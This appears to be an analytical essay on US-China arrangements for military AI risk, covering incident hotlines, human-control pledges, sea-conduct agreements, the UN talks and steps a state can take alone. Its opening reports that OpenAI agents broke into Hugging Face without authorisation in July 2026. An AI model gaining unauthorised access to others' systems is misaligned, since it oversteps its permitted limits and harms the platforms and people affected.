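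That is unfair to an owner who doesn't yet know what its software has done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that one likely trigger for a notice will be agents gaining unauthorised access to the other country's computers. He says both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

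Deciding which events require a notice is difficult. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, but only if this could create a risk of nuclear war, which an officer still had to judge. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile because they had not received Norway's announcement of the launch, made weeks earlier.

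Rivals can report incidents to each other over a hotline, but neither can tell which incidents the other leaves unreported, and either may refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence chiefs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. This seems right, though a hotline would still be too slow for two automated systems that respond to each other every 30 seconds.

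### What November produced

The United States and China held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Unless the governments connect the new channel to their armed forces, a report of a stray drone might have to pass through officials who mainly handle tariffs.

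Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed the next round of talks for the 27th. No account of that session or its results seems to have become public by early December.

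Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military operations. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, and a meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks, according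 to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is also unclear what they would monitor. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If approving a whole operation is enough, almost any military already complies. Human review also did not prevent a school in Minab from being approved as a target.

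### Declarations about human control and testing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House account of the meeting, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia joined neither statement.

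The 2024 statement rules out a machine that launches weapons by itself, but it doesn't cover the software used to warn a leader of an attack. A president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from a neural network would still have complied with the statement. The American commitment of 2022 was wider, since it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision, but it still allows AI in a warning system if a person stays involved.

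Nobody outside a nuclear command centre can check whether its staff keep either promise. The promises also cannot be shown to have worked, because no state is known to have been about to hand over the decision. The statement may still be useful inside each government, because an official who opposes an automated launch system can cite the leader's words.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, aims to prevent accidents. Governments that endorse it say they will give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, train users to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early draft called for human control over nuclear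 weapons, but the final version left that out.

These commitments are sensible and cover decision support as well as weapons. But outsiders can't observe whether states keep most of them, and the declaration sets no minimum amount of testing. Less than three years after launching it, the United States set its target of fielding new models within 30 days of release. The declaration requires so little that the Pentagon could argue this target is compatible with it.

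### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "autonomous incidents" agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other countries' forces, which is easier to observe, and would give militaries a way to discuss what went wrong.

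One model for rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies concluded in 1972 after years of dangerous harassment. It bans mock attacks, such as aiming guns or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and requires ships to keep clear of each other and signal their manoeuvres. Naval officers met almost every year to go through complaints, usually out of public view. The agreement doesn't limit the number or type of ships either side can have, and crews can see for themselves whether the other side is complying.

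Serious incidents became less common, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in 1985. It worked partly because neither navy wanted a collision. The rules worked less well when a government wanted to show its objection to the other side's actions. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there. China and the United States have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

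Such rules have an extra advantage for autonomous vehicles. "Stay 500 metres from any warship" is a requirement about distance and speed, so engineers can test it thoroughly and may be able to prove that a small controller obeys it. A rival doesn't have to understand the rest of the software to predict that part of the vehicle's behaviour.

No rivals seem to have signed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems yet, although they have already had incidents involving drones. In December 2016 a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke the next day. People provoked both incidents, so neither shows what happens when a drone's own software makes the dangerous move.

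Horowitz and Scharre also suggest **marking autonomous vehicles**, with a flag or lights for example. If a patrol boat swerves towards a frigate, the frigate's captain might be slower to see a threat if the boat's markings indicate that no one is steering. But the captain can't check whether the markings are true. A state could mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous and then blame the software for a deliberate provocation. Markings might also encourage attacks, because destroying an empty boat kills nobody. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His restraint helped keep the peace but did less to deter further attacks on drones.

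**Sharing test standards** would make accidents rarer. States have helped rivals with safety before. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the coded locks that keep anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans too. Better testing would improve a rival's weapons more than the locks did, since a targeting system that mistakes fewer buses for launchers also finds more real launchers. Governments would probably find it easier to share methods, such as how to count repeated runs or when a model update requires a new test, than the tests themselves. A government could read its rival's standard but still not know whether the rival's engineers followed it.

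### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but failed to open treaty negotiations at their 2021 review conference. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement for the next review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026.

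The talks run by consensus, so one country can block a result that nearly all the others want. The General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it approved further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

Even if the review conference agreed to negotiate, a treaty would be years away and would not address much of the problem. The experts' draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, not software that recommends a target to an officer or warns a president of an attack. A treaty could still reduce the number of weapons able to start a fight by mistake, for instance by limiting where and for how long they operate, and rivals could observe some of those limits.

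### What a state can do alone

Some of the most useful measures need no agreement between rivals. A state can give its leaders longer to decide, chiefly by not relying on plans to launch before enemy missiles land. NORAD needed about eight minutes to dismiss the alarm of 1979, and Petrov needed 23 minutes to be sure that his was false. Waiting half an hour would give most such errors time to come to light. This policy suits states whose forces would mostly survive an attack.

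Some of what rivals can do is visible from outside. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert without waiting for a treaty, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that Soviet bombers would stand down too. Satellites could show whether bombers stood armed beside their runways. Taking bombers off alert also made it less likely that one side's alert would set off the other's, as people had feared in 1980.

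**Independent sensors** help a leader use that time well, because a second source that fails for different reasons can expose a false alarm. A state can add them without consulting anyone, but sharing the data with a rival has proved much harder. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging early-warning data, but it never opened.

A state can also **keep AI out of launch decisions** whether or not its rivals do. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This policy protects the United States from its own software even if other countries don't believe it. To get the full benefit, a government would also have to monitor how its warning systems use AI, because if every officer sees only an AI's summary, the software has largely settled the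 decision that people formally make.

**Publishing test practices** is comparatively easy. The United States and Britain already publish their main policies. Publication lets a rival see who must approve a system and what triggers a new test. It could also correct a rival's exaggerated idea of what the software can do, particularly if the state admits where its tests are weak. The state can't reveal much about those weaknesses, though, because an enemy could use a figure for accuracy in fog to decide when to move.

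### Can a promise make things worse?

Critics of unverified agreements have good examples. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1994 the United States and Russia announced that they would stop aiming missiles at each other. President Clinton often told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, although nobody could check where the missiles were aimed and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes.

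A false promise that humans control military AI could make an accident look deliberate. Suppose one state believes its rival's assurance that a person approves every major military operation. If the rival's software then attacks by mistake, the first state has more reason to think that somebody ordered the attack.

Whether to rely on a promise depends on the stakes, just as acting on an alarm does. If relaxing its guard would hurt a state nine times as much when the rival cheats as it would help when the rival complies, the state should relax only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of compliance. The promise itself should not make the state more confident if a rival that planned to cheat would be just as likely to make it. This is a strong argument against giving up a defence because of the Shenzhen understanding, but a much weaker one against a measure that lets the state keep its guard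 up, or one that benefits the state even if the rival does nothing.

| Measure | Can the rival's compliance be seen? | What a state gains if its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Messages yes, unreported incidents no | A way to explain its own accidents |
| Human control of nuclear use | No | Protection from its own software |
| 2023 declaration | Mostly no | Fewer accidents of its own, if it follows the text |
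| Conduct rules at sea | Yes | Early evidence of bad intent |
| Marks on autonomous vehicles | The mark yes, its truth no | Very little |
| Shared test standards | The documents yes, the practice no | Possibly safer software on both sides |
| Longer decision time | Partly | Nearly all the benefit, if its forces can survive |
| Independent sensors | Partly | All the benefit |

A rival can abuse even a sound measure, for example by using the incident channel to report a fake accident and gain an hour for a second attack. The state receiving the message can protect itself by keeping its air defences ready while it asks questions, and by delaying only the steps that it couldn't reverse. It would then lose little if the report was false, and might avoid a war if it was true.
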